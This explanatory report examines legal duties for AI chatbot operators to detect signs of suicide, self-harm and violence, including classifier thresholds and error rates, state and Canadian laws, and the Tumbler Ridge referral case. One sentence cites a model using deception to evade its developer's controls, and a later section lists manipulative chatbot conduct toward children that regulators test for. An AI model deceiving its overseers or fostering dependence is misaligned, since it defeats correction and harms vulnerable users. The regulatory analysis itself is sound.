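# Warning signs and detection thresholds in monitoring duties for AI developers

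## What is a duty to watch for warning signs?

A monitoring duty is a legal requirement to look for specified signs of harm. For decades, banks have had to watch accounts for signs of money laundering, and drug makers have had to watch for side effects after a medicine goes on sale. Legislators in the European Union, Canada and a growing number of US states have passed or proposed similar rules for artificial intelligence. Some of these rules apply to operators, the companies that offer chatbots to the public, whether or not they built the underlying model. Others apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. The laws define these developers by computing power and sometimes by revenue.

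A warning sign is something observable that indicates a harm is more likely, such as a user's statement, a test result or a rise in complaints. A threshold is the point at which a warning sign triggers a required step.

### Looking, recording, reporting and intervening

A duty to look for danger does not by itself require a company to act on what it finds, though other duties may accompany it. A record-keeping duty requires the company to preserve evidence for later examination. A reporting duty requires it to tell an outsider, such as the police or a regulator. A duty to intervene requires it to change the course of events, for instance by ending a chat or showing the user a hotline number.

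American law on child sexual abuse material requires online providers to report it but expressly does not require them to look for it. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a provider must report an apparent offence as soon as reasonably possible after it gains "actual knowledge" of the facts. The report goes to the CyberTipline, a clearinghouse run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. If the facts indicate only that someone may be planning an offence, reporting is optional. A later subsection states that the section does not require a provider to monitor its users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for such facts. A provider that searches will therefore have more to report than one that doesn't, and it takes on legal exposure when it finds something. The amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*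 show that Congress raised that exposure in 2024. A large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report for a second time now faces a fine of up to $1,000,000. Providers must also preserve the contents of a report for a year, up from 90 days.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, has the same structure but a lower trigger. In the text from the Council of the European Union (2022), Article 18 requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to inform the authorities promptly once they learn of information raising a suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including a crime that is only "likely to take place". Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor what users store or send. Under Article 7, a provider does not lose its protection from liability solely because it looked for illegal content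 in good faith, which reduces the incentive to stay ignorant.

New York has the reverse arrangement. Its law on AI companions, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), requires operators to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm. When an operator detects either, it must give the user a notice pointing to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. The section does not require the operator to tell the police, a parent or a regulator, or to keep a record. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found the same pairing of detection and referral to crisis services in all twelve state laws. California's version, in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), also requires operators, from July 1, 2027, to tell the state's Office of Suicide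 Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The report may not contain personal information about users.

A rule can also require record-keeping alone. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems, a category that covers uses such as hiring and policing, to be technically able to log events automatically over their lifetime. The logs are meant to support later monitoring, which other articles govern. Article 12 itself does not require anyone to read them. It takes effect in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and in August 2028 for the rest.

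Canada's Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, mixes the duties less obviously. The government introduced it on June 10, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), and Geist's *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) describes committee hearings that were still under way at the start of December. Under section 51, as reproduced in Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34*, a chatbot would have to break off immediately when a user expresses suicidal ideation, an intention to self-harm or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. It would then have to direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. The section does not mention detection, but an operator cannot respond to a statement its system has not detected, so the duty to intervene also requires the operator to watch for such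 statements.

DLA Piper reads that clause as a response to the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in British Columbia. But the published clauses on police contact are weaker than the clause on interruption. A social media service would have to disclose the criteria, "if any", that it uses to decide whether to notify the police of a threat to someone's life. The words "if any" would allow a service to have no criteria. The bill would also require social media services to keep violence-inciting content for one year after they block it, and then to destroy it.

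Lawmakers have good reason to keep the four duties apart, because the burdens fall on different people. Looking affects every user, since a system has to scan harmless conversations to find the dangerous ones. Reporting affects only the people the system flags, but it may lead to an officer visiting their home.

### What there is to watch

Most of these examples concern what users say. If a user tells a companion chatbot that she has been saving up pills, for instance, the operator's system should detect it.

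A company can also watch what the model does or can do, even when no user has said anything alarming. A test before release might show that a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen, or staff might discover that a model has used deception to get around its developer's controls. California's frontier AI law treats deception of that kind as a critical safety incident, which developers must report, normally within 15 days.

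A warning sign can also be a harm that recurs across many users. Suppose a chatbot's operator usually receives five complaints a month that the chatbot encouraged someone to stop taking prescribed medicine, and in the month after an update it receives sixty. Any one complaint might reflect a misunderstanding or an odd conversation, so the warning sign is the increase. Section 56 of the Canadian bill would provide some of the data for this kind of monitoring. It would require chatbot operators to give users a way to flag harmful replies and failures to respond to a crisis, and to disclose how many flags they received.

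A pattern across users differs from a pattern within one person's history. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that a message can look harmless alone while a long conversation, or several conversations, suggests something more worrying. Detecting this still means monitoring what one user says, but over a longer stretch of text.

### One conversation, several thresholds

Suppose a man spends several evenings complaining to a chatbot about a former manager, and on the last evening asks which entrance to the office stays unlocked after six. The company runs a classifier, a program that scores how likely a message, conversation or account is to belong to a category. It rates the conversation 0.83 out of 1 for planned violence. The company has set its cut-off at 0.70, so the conversation goes into a queue for review. If the score had been 0.69, probably no employee would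 have read it.

In rough outline, the later stages at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, begin with trained reviewers. They assess the flagged conversation in context, along with relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time, because an automated system may detect a signal but miss the intent behind it. The reviewers can dismiss the case, find a violation of the company's usage policies, or escalate it. A limited number of cases with indicators of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation against structured criteria.

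What happens next depends on which threshold the case has crossed. If the violation is serious enough for a ban, the man loses his account, and the matter usually stays between him and the company. A referral, meaning a report to police about a user who the company thinks may harm someone, requires "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI says its referral criteria are flexible because a user may never state the target, means and timing of an attack. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, possible signs of acute distress may lead the company to notify the parent, again after human review. OpenAI's description of this process includes no cut-off score or error rate for any stage.

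The order of the stages matters because even a company willing to call the police won't do so in a case that its classifier scored too low. Crisis rules can also remove the review stage. If a chatbot has to interrupt a conversation "immediately", as section 51 of the Canadian bill would require, a reviewer has no time to look at the conversation first. The classifier's cut-off is then the only threshold, and nobody can correct its mistakes before they affect users.

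### Counting the mistakes

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake. A missed warning, or false negative, is a real case that the system did not flag. A false alarm, or false positive, is a flagged case that was not real. Four quantities describe how often each occurs:

- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the system flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone.
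- **Precision**, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are real.
- The **base rate** is how common real cases are among everything the system checks.

In an invented example, a system checks 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are real cases, so the base rate is 0.1%. The system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
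|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless conversations | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The precision is 900 divided by 10,890, or about 8%. Roughly eleven flags in every twelve are false alarms, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a hundred. The reason is that harmless conversations outnumber real cases by 999 to 1, so 1% of the first group is a much larger number than 90% of the second. In general:

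precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

The base rate can affect precision more than anything else in this formula. If one conversation in a hundred were a real case, the same classifier would have a precision of about 48%. At one in 100,000, it would flag 9 real cases along with about 10,000 harmless ones, a precision below 0.1%. A planned shooting is far rarer than a suicidal thought, so a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity for both would produce many more false alarms per real case when looking for shootings.

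Human review is a second test, applied to a smaller set of conversations in which real cases are more common. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the real cases that reach them and correctly clear 95% of the harmless ones. Of the 10,890 flagged conversations, they would pass on 810 real cases and about 500 false alarms, which raises precision to 62%. But they would also dismiss 90 real cases, so the two tests together would miss 190, compared with 100 for the first test alone. At five minutes per conversation, reviewing them all would take about 900 hours.

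A company can also move the cut-off. The scores of real cases and harmless conversations overlap, because a novelist's draft may read much like a plan and a real plan may read like idle talk, so any cut-off will flag some harmless conversations and miss some real cases. If raising it cut sensitivity to 70% and raised specificity to 99.9%, false alarms would fall from 9,990 to 999, but missed warnings would rise from 100 to 300. If lowering it instead raised sensitivity to 97% and cut specificity to 95%, missed warnings would fall to 30, but false alarms would rise to 49,950.

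Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a company needs a classifier that separates the two groups better, perhaps by using the whole conversation instead of only the last message. With 95% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, missed warnings fall to 50 and false alarms to 4,995. Precision is still only 16% because real cases are as rare as before.

### What a lawmaker has to settle

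The drafters of a monitoring duty have to decide which signs the company must look for. New York's section covers suicidal ideation and self-harm. The Canadian clause adds an intention to kill or seriously injure someone else, which has a different base rate, and monitoring for it produces additional false alarms.

The next decision is what level of concern triggers a required step. The laws and bills describe this level in words, such as a user who "expresses" an intention, a provider that has "actual knowledge", or information that gives rise to "a suspicion". None of these phrases corresponds to a specific score, such as 0.70 or 0.80. Unless a regulator sets the score, the company chooses it, and that choice determines how many warning signs the company will miss.

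The right threshold also depends on the action that follows. For most people an unneeded hotline notice is a small annoyance, but an unneeded police visit may be frightening or dangerous, so a threshold that suits showing the notice can be far too low for referring someone to the police. The gap between the two thresholds should depend on how much harm each kind of error does.

Lawmakers have said least about proving that detection is accurate. California's *Companion chatbots* law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but sets no minimum sensitivity or precision. The Canadian bill's clause on labelling AI-generated content would require the regulator to consider both how well a service labels such content and how well it avoids labelling other content by mistake. Section 51 of the bill, on users in crisis, contains no such test.

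The Digital Services Act comes closer to a general rule. Article 15, in the text from the Council of the European Union, requires online services above a certain size to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation tools at least once a year. The article does not specify which indicators, and the choice matters a great deal because accuracy alone can be misleading. The classifier in the table is right for 98.99% of conversations, but a program that never flagged anything would be right for 99.9% of them while missing all 1,000 real cases.

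## Which signs of crisis must chatbots detect?

Every US state law on companion chatbots requires operators to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm in what users write. Suicidal ideation means thinking about ending one's life, and ranges from a passing wish not to wake up to a detailed plan. Of the twelve laws that Tobey and colleagues compared, those of New York, California and Hawaii were in force at the start of September 2026. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Most of the laws prohibit operators from offering a companion chatbot in the state without a crisis protocol.

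Georgia and Washington add eating disorders to the list, and Connecticut, Hawaii and Rhode Island add violence against others, according to the law firm ZwillGen. These additions can apply to what the operator must detect, what the chatbot must not write, or both. Five states (California, Connecticut, Georgia, Oregon and Washington) expressly require operators to stop the chatbot from producing content that encourages or describes self-harm. Hawaii and Rhode Island are not among them, so their additions presumably concern detection.

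The laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. Most apply only to chatbots that seem human and maintain a relationship over many conversations, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. All except Hawaii's exempt chatbots for business purposes or narrow functions. Under Colorado's proposed rules, a chatbot that answers billing questions would count as narrow only if it cannot hold a conversation about suicide or self-harm. A company that builds its billing assistant on a general-purpose model without restricting it could therefore have to run a crisis protocol.

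### The trigger words

| Law | Signs | What triggers the duty | Required action | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Suicidal ideation, self-harm | Detection, after "reasonable efforts" | Notice pointing to a crisis service | November 2025 |
| California (SB 243) | Suicidal ideation, suicide, self-harm | The user "expresses" one of them | Notice pointing to a crisis service | January 2026 |
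| Hawaii | Suicidal ideation, self-harm, violence against others | The user expresses one of them | Referral to a crisis service | By September 2026 |
| Oregon | Suicidal ideation, self-harm | The user expresses one of them, or continues to after a referral | Referral, then "additional intervention" | 2027 |
| Colorado (HB26-1263) | Suicidal ideation, self-harm | A prompt about either; "repeated or severe crisis indicators" | Referral, then escalation | January 1, 2027 |
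| Canada (Bill C-34, section 51) | Suicidal ideation, self-harm, violence against others | The user "expresses" ideation, or an "intention" to self-harm, kill or seriously injure | Immediate interruption and direction to a human crisis service | Not yet law |

Small differences in wording change what a detector has to catch. California's requirement applies when a user expresses suicidal ideation. Colorado's protocol has to cover "user prompts regarding" it, according to the summary in *Pre-Rulemaking for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), by the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum. Read literally, Colorado's wording would cover a student who asks for suicide statistics, even though he has expressed nothing about himself. The operator's protocol could still respond to him differently than to a user who discloses suicidal thoughts.

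In 2026, California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) added requirements for chatbots available to children. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* lists documented risk assessments, age checks, a published child safety policy, limits on advertising and data use, and default settings that only a parent can change. These duties concern how an operator assesses and runs its service. The duty to detect signs of crisis is still the one in SB 243, which took effect at the start of 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*.

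Oregon's law requires the operator to provide "additional intervention" if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has given them crisis resources. The operator must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what that intervention will be. To comply, the system has to keep a record that it has already made a referral. A program that scores each message separately and keeps no record could satisfy New York's rule on notices but would fail Oregon's.

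Sources disagree about how many states require a scientific method of detection. Tobey and colleagues wrote that, besides Oregon's, only Hawaii's law refers even indirectly to clinical practice, by calling for "evidence-based methods" of measuring suicidal ideation. ZwillGen counts five such states: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii and Oregon. It is right about at least California, whose statute contains the phrase "evidence-based methods." Colorado's draft rules define the phrase as a term used in the state's act.

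The first-reading version of Canada's *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) is the strictest text in the table, and it sets different thresholds for different signs. A suicidal thought is enough to trigger section 51, but for self-harm and violence the user has to express an intention. Someone who writes "sometimes I think about cutting again" has arguably expressed a thought but not an intention, so the section might not apply.

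Section 51 is also less qualified than similar provisions. New York requires "reasonable efforts", and sections 49 and 53 of the Canadian bill require measures "adequate to mitigate the risk" of harmful content and behaviour. Section 51 requires measures that "cause the service to immediately interrupt" the conversation when a user expresses one of the signs. Taken literally, this means a company fails to comply whenever its service misses a sign, although the bill gives companies that took proper care a due diligence defence. The crisis service must also suit the situation and be open when the user writes.

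Section 52 of the bill would let the government prescribe further measures for the same situations, possibly including a standard for detection. Section 53 covers the chatbot's own conduct, such as posing as a doctor or encouraging suicide. Section 58 would require operators to assess how well their measures reduce the risks of harmful content and harmful behaviour, and to describe the indicators they use. They would also have to explain how they comply with section 51, but the requirement to assess effectiveness doesn't mention missed crises.

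### Turning a phrase into a test

Before a classifier can detect "suicidal ideation," someone has to write instructions for it or label thousands of example messages to train it, and in doing so has to settle questions that the laws leave open.

One question is how directly a user must express suicidal intent before a chatbot has to detect it. "I want to kill myself" is explicit, "Everyone would be better off without me" is implicit, and "I'm so tired" is ambiguous. FPF told Colorado's regulators that systems are more likely to detect explicit statements of intent than ambiguous or indirect ones. It asked them not to imply that an operator can know with certainty whether a user is suicidal. FPF would instead judge operators by whether they have a reasonable, documented process for identifying risk, and whether they test and update it.

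Severity is another. Clinicians have graded suicidal thoughts for years, and the best-known tool is the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale. It sorts suicidal ideation into five levels:

1. a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up
2. thoughts of killing oneself, without a method in mind
3. thoughts that include a method, without any intention to act
4. some intention to act, without a worked-out plan
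5. a specific plan, with some intention to carry it out

The short screening version has a question for each level, but people who have had no thoughts of suicide skip the higher ones. It then covers behaviour, including past attempts and preparations such as collecting pills, writing a note or giving away valuables. Clinics commonly treat level 4, level 5 or recent suicidal behaviour as high risk.

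An operator could adopt those levels fairly easily, for example by showing a hotline number at level 1, changing the chatbot's manner at level 3 and sending the conversation to a human reviewer at level 4. Establishing a user's level is harder, because the Columbia scale relies on someone asking questions, and chatbot users mostly volunteer what they want to say. If a user writes that she wishes she were dead and nobody asks whether she has a plan, a classifier that treats the missing answer as a "no" will place her at level 1 when she may belong at level 5. Studies that validated the questionnaire don't show that software can infer its answers from a conversation about something else. The chatbot could ask the questions itself, but it would have to do so before the law requires it to break off the conversation.

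The choice of scale also affects who gets priority: the Columbia scale and the Patient Health Questionnaire, a common depression survey, both have research behind them, but they would put different people first. Item 9 of the questionnaire asks how often over the past two weeks the person has thought that they would be better off dead or thought of hurting themselves, with answers from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). A man who has thought every day for a month that he would be better off dead, but has never considered acting on it, scores 3 on this item and is at level 1 of 5 on the Columbia scale. A man who made a plan for the first time yesterday might score only 1 on the item and reach level 5 on the Columbia scale.

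Operators must also decide how much history to review. To notice that someone has written "I can't do this anymore" on nine nights out of ten, an operator must link conversations to one person and keep some record of them. This conflicts with the usual privacy principle of holding as little sensitive data as possible. FPF suggested that lawmakers specify what data an operator may use to detect risk, how long it may keep the data and what limits apply after a warning sign appears.

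Colorado's draft rules show how this conflict might be resolved for children. By default, a chatbot could not remember a minor's earlier sessions to personalise its replies. But operators would not have to delete data kept for the minimum period necessary to meet a safety obligation, including protecting a minor. An operator could therefore keep a record that a fifteen-year-old has had two crisis referrals this month, while the chatbot starts each conversation afresh.

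Fiction, research and ordinary exaggeration can also resemble signs of crisis. A novelist may ask for a suicide note in a character's voice, a nurse may ask which overdoses are most dangerous, and people often say that their commute is killing them. The word "expresses" suggests that the user must be speaking for himself, which would exclude the novelist's character. But a user in danger may also write about a character, either because it's easier to say or because the chatbot refuses a direct question. The surrounding conversation helps distinguish the two. A writer usually asks about plot and dialogue too, while a user whose character shares his job, divorce and medications deserves closer attention. The laws don't contain a separate test for such cases.

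### Colorado's draft definitions

Colorado has gone further than the other states to fill these gaps. Its Chatbot Safety Act, passed in May 2026, doesn't require detailed rules, but it lets the attorney general ask operators for additional measures of how well their safeguards and detection protocols work. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that the office chose to write rules to clarify the obligations. FPF had asked the office to define "repeated or severe crisis indicators", which trigger escalation under the act.

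The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, filed on August 11, 2026, define crisis indicators as signs of suicidal ideation or self-harm risk. Indicators are "repeated" if they "recur throughout a user's interactions" with the service, and "severe" if they "reflect a heightened level of risk" under an evidence-based method. They have to meet only one of these two criteria.

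The part about repetition refers to the user's interactions with the service in general, so an operator couldn't avoid it by treating each chat separately. But it gives no minimum number of signs and no time period. Two mentions in one evening might count as recurring, or the word "throughout" might require signs in most of the user's conversations over several months. An operator that wants to escalate few cases could choose the second reading.

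How severe the signs must be depends on the method used to measure them. The draft defines an evidence-based method as one that researchers have validated and have tested for "reliability, validity, sensitivity, and specificity". It names the Columbia scale, item 9 of the Patient Health Questionnaire, a short set of screening questions called the ASQ, and a framework for clinicians called SAFE-T. It doesn't specify which score on any of them amounts to a heightened risk, so an operator using the Columbia scale could escalate at level 2 or wait until level 5, and could defend either choice under the draft. The definition also requires testing without specifying how well a method must perform, such as a minimum sensitivity or specificity.

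The draft's rules on annual reports come closest to setting a detection standard. An operator would have to state how many crisis referrals it made, how many conversations took place in the same period, and what share of the referrals responded to messages that "actually involved" suicidal ideation or self-harm risk. That share is the precision of the referrals. The draft sets no minimum precision and doesn't require operators to report sensitivity, the share of such messages that led to a referral.

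This omission could reward the wrong behaviour. If each flag in the previous section's worked example led to a referral, the operator would report an accuracy of about 8%, and the required figures would not include the 100 real cases it missed. With the higher cut-off, the operator would miss 300 people but report an accuracy of 41%, so anyone comparing the two reports would probably prefer the second.

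As a partial remedy, the draft would require operators to describe how they identify and measure failures of their protocols, including failures to detect signs of crisis, and to report the values of their metrics over time. Operators would choose the metrics themselves. The department could demand the underlying records, which an operator would have to produce within 30 days. The draft also gives examples of what a protocol description could include: the thresholds for human review, the treatment of implicit and ambiguous signs, and the way the system tells genuine risk from figurative or hypothetical language. Because these are only examples, an operator might leave some of them out.

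Colorado's draft rules are tougher on age checks than on detecting suicidal users. A method of estimating age would have to be reasonably effective at identifying users under 18, perform consistently, and have accuracy rates in line with the industry's. Operators would also have to report how often they mistook minors for adults and adults for minors. When they look for suicidal users, the draft requires them to count only false alarms. One reason may be that operators often learn a user's real age later but rarely learn what happened to someone who stopped typing.

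The draft also appears to contain a date error, because the first report would be due by July 1, 2027, halfway through the calendar year it would cover.

The revised interim draft that the department issued on October 6 may have changed these definitions. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that the new version kept its starting date of January 1, 2027. The attorney general offered businesses only a statement that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjusted. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months after the final rules were published.

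The public hearing took place on October 26. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups asked for changes and more time. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two consumer and children's groups urged stronger rules. As of early December, the rules appeared not to have been adopted. The act takes effect on January 1 whether or not they are, so operators may have to decide for themselves what counts as "repeated or severe" during its first weeks.

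### Delusion and emotional dependence

Suicidal intent is hard to detect, but a user can state it, whereas people with delusions don't normally report having them. A user who believes that his neighbours are sending him messages through the television will describe the messages as fact. To recognise the delusion, a system has to judge that the belief is false, that the user holds it firmly against the evidence, and that it isn't part of his religion or culture. Sometimes it will lack the information to judge any of these. "My manager is reading my texts" may be a symptom of paranoia, or it may be true because the employer owns the phone.

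Emotional dependence poses a different problem because nobody has fixed where it begins. FPF found the term undefined in Colorado's law and in enacted or pending laws in Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York and Washington. It said the term might refer to symptoms resembling addiction, such as difficulty disengaging or a fear of abandonment, or to a broader pattern in which a chatbot encourages people to use it in place of friends and family.

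Hours of use are not enough to decide the question under either meaning. A housebound man who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day may have more contact with other people than before, perhaps because it helps him write to them, while a teenager who uses one for twenty minutes may have stopped confiding in anyone else. The operator sees the conversations but not the rest of the person's life, and people say things like "you're the only one who gets me" to each other often enough that such a statement proves little.

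Colorado and Canada mostly avoid having to diagnose the user by looking at what the chatbot does. For minors, Colorado's law requires reasonable measures against replies that simulate emotional dependence, and the August draft turns this into behaviour that an operator can test for. The operator would run realistic scenarios to see whether the chatbot:

- encourages a child to withdraw from parents or other trusted adults
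- suggests keeping the conversations secret
- presents itself as the child's main or only relationship
- uses loneliness, guilt or the threat of abandonment to keep the child talking

Regulators would also consider whether the safeguards still worked after a model update and whether the operator acted on reports from users. Section 53 of the Canadian bill is similar but isn't limited to children. It targets "manipulative engagement techniques" that encourage an attachment in a way that may lead the user to "withdraw socially or disconnect from reality". The phrase "disconnect from reality" is the bill's closest reference to delusion, but it describes an effect of the chatbot's conduct. Neither text expressly requires an operator to find users who are already dependent or deluded.

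With this approach, a tester who knows nothing about a child's state of mind can still check whether a chatbot told the child to keep a secret. But people can also become dependent on a chatbot that does nothing on the list, since it may be enough that the chatbot is patient, agreeable and available in the middle of the night.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would have required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, a human would have had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact, which goes well beyond showing a hotline notice. The assessment of dependence would have covered every user, including the great majority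 who have no problem.

OpenAI also tries to identify such users as a matter of company policy. In October 2025 it described three categories of sensitive conversation in ChatGPT: psychosis or mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. The suicide category is closest to the wording of the state laws and includes indirect as well as explicit signs. For delusion, the company's written guidance focuses on how the model replies. The model should avoid affirming beliefs that have no basis in reality and may be connected with mental distress, so it can respond with care without first diagnosing the user.

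For emotional reliance, OpenAI looks for signs of an exclusive attachment to the model that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, obligations or well-being. This is narrower than "emotional dependence" in the state laws, because the attachment must harm the rest of the person's life. A classifier can look for mentions of that harm, such as a user saying they skipped work to keep chatting or stopped answering a sister's calls, but it will miss users who never mention what they have given up. Even clinicians who worked with OpenAI's categories didn't always agree about particular replies.

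### One message under three laws

Suppose a woman who has used a companion chatbot for several months writes to it, "Found a home for the dog today and finally sorted the insurance. After Friday nobody has to worry about me." The message doesn't mention death or injury, but she may be preparing to kill herself. Or she may be about to enter a residential treatment programme, or to start a job overseas after a long period of unemployment.

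In New York, the operator must show her the crisis notice if its system flags the message. The chatbot can then continue the conversation and ask her what happens on Friday. If the system doesn't flag the message, the operator may have broken the law, depending on whether "reasonable efforts" include looking for indirect statements, which the statute doesn't specify.

Colorado's act would also call for a referral if the operator treats the message as a sign of suicidal ideation, and the operator would then have to consider escalation. She hasn't said anything similar before, so the sign isn't repeated, but it may be severe. The Columbia scale's question about behaviour covers preparations such as giving away valued possessions, and rehoming a dog could well be one of them. On that scale the message therefore suggests either a high risk or none, depending on what she means, and a cautious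 middle score would be wrong in both cases. If the operator makes a referral and she then explains that she is going into treatment for alcoholism, the referral would lower the accuracy figure in the operator's annual report under the August draft.

Under section 51 of the Canadian bill, the operator has to decide whether the message "expresses" suicidal ideation. If it does, the chatbot must interrupt the conversation at once, and asking about Friday first would prolong it. If it doesn't, the section requires nothing, and the chatbot is free to ask. Finding out what she means is the most useful thing the chatbot could do, but it is clearly lawful only if the operator has already concluded that she hasn't expressed a suicidal thought.

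### Vague triggers and fixed lists

Critics of broadly worded duties can make a strong case from this example. An operator that faces a penalty for missing a suicidal user, but none for interrupting a user who isn't at risk, will set its system to interrupt in every doubtful case. Users who are grieving or writing about a difficult childhood will keep receiving hotline numbers they didn't ask for. Some will stop mentioning their feelings to the chatbot, which will leave fewer signs to detect. Others may be interrupted while disclosing something for the first time. FPF warned that unclear drafting would leave operators uncertain about their legal obligations and the consequences of acting on sensitive statements.

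A published list of words and phrases would tell operators exactly what to look for and let an inspector check the software in an afternoon, but it would miss some users in crisis. The woman with the dog used no phrase that would appear on such a list, and neither did the user in the previous section who had been saving up pills. People who want to avoid an interruption would also learn the list quickly and switch to slang or misspellings. A list wouldn't reliably reduce false alarms either, because "kill myself" turns up in jokes, song lyrics and complaints about homework.

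The objection is therefore strongest against section 51, which combines a broad trigger with an immediate interruption. A broad trigger does less damage in New York, where a mistaken flag produces a notice and the conversation continues. Canada could reduce the problem by letting the chatbot ask a short clarifying question when a statement is ambiguous, and by reserving the interruption for explicit statements or for users whose answers indicate a plan. The question would add a delay of one message, which could matter in a few cases, but it would give the system a better basis for its decision than a single ambiguous sentence.

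Regulators can make a duty more precise without listing forbidden words. FPF proposed that Colorado list the minimum elements of a protocol, including how the operator handles ambiguous statements and tests its system, without prescribing the technology. Its letter also describes New York's proposed rules for estimating users' ages, which set accuracy standards, illustrate them with examples and identify some methods that aren't good enough. A similar rule for crisis detection could include a published set of test conversations, such as those with the novelist, the nurse and the woman who has found a home for her dog, and state how many of the real crises a system must detect and how many of the harmless conversations it must not flag.

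## When should a threat of violence go to the police?

A crisis notice can help a suicidal user, but it doesn't protect a colleague whom the user has threatened to kill. In the United States and Canada, the company decides whether to tell the police. The current debate centres on a user who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article for a Minnesota law journal, Van Dort found no US or Canadian law that required OpenAI to report that user.

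### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

In spring 2025 a teenager named Jesse Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she thought about carrying out "a mass casualty attack" or attacking the police. ChatGPT replied that violent thoughts without intent to act were more common than people realised. She answered that she enjoyed the thoughts, and wrote, "I sometimes think about actually doing bad things, I just haven't." *Barbie with a body count* (Johnson, 2026) takes the exchange from complaints that victims' families have filed against OpenAI. Less redacted versions of the complaints became public on December 8, 2026.

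OpenAI's automated system flagged her account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, 2026, Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that human reviewers then had to determine whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account but did not refer her, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). Van Dort, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts.

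The plaintiffs give a different account of that decision. One complaint, summarised in EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), alleges that OpenAI's investigations team recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company rejected the recommendation twice. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, also reported a claim that the global affairs team, led by a political strategist, blocked the referral. OpenAI denies this, and denies that the decision was meant to protect its valuation or public image. It says its chief executive, Sam Altman, was not involved. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

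After the ban, she used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but found this account only after her name became public.

Johnson doesn't date some of the most alarming exchanges in the complaints. In one, the user told ChatGPT that she had access to firearms and enjoyed playing with explosives. In another, she asked whether she should carry out a shooting at West Edmonton Mall, and later wrote that she was going to do it. If she wrote these messages before the June review, her first ChatGPT account contained a named target and a statement of intent, and the decision not to refer it to the police is hard to defend. If she wrote them afterwards, the main failure was that OpenAI didn't recognise a banned user, and a lower referral threshold alone would not have fixed that.

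On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

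### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter states that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police "if it were discovered today". This is mainly because OpenAI's criteria no longer depend on a stated target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts also help assess difficult cases.

The company also changed its wording, from the credible and imminent *planning* that reviewers looked for in June 2025 to an imminent and credible *risk* in the current policy. A user who writes every night about how good it would feel to shoot strangers, and mentions that there are rifles in the house, might be a risk even if he hasn't planned anything in the chat.

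But OpenAI's criteria still include the word "imminent", which fits this case badly. About eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so the attack was not imminent in the ordinary sense in June 2025. If the account would qualify today, either the reviewers had seen signs that she might act soon, or OpenAI now uses "imminent" to mean something closer to "serious", and its published criteria don't make clear which.

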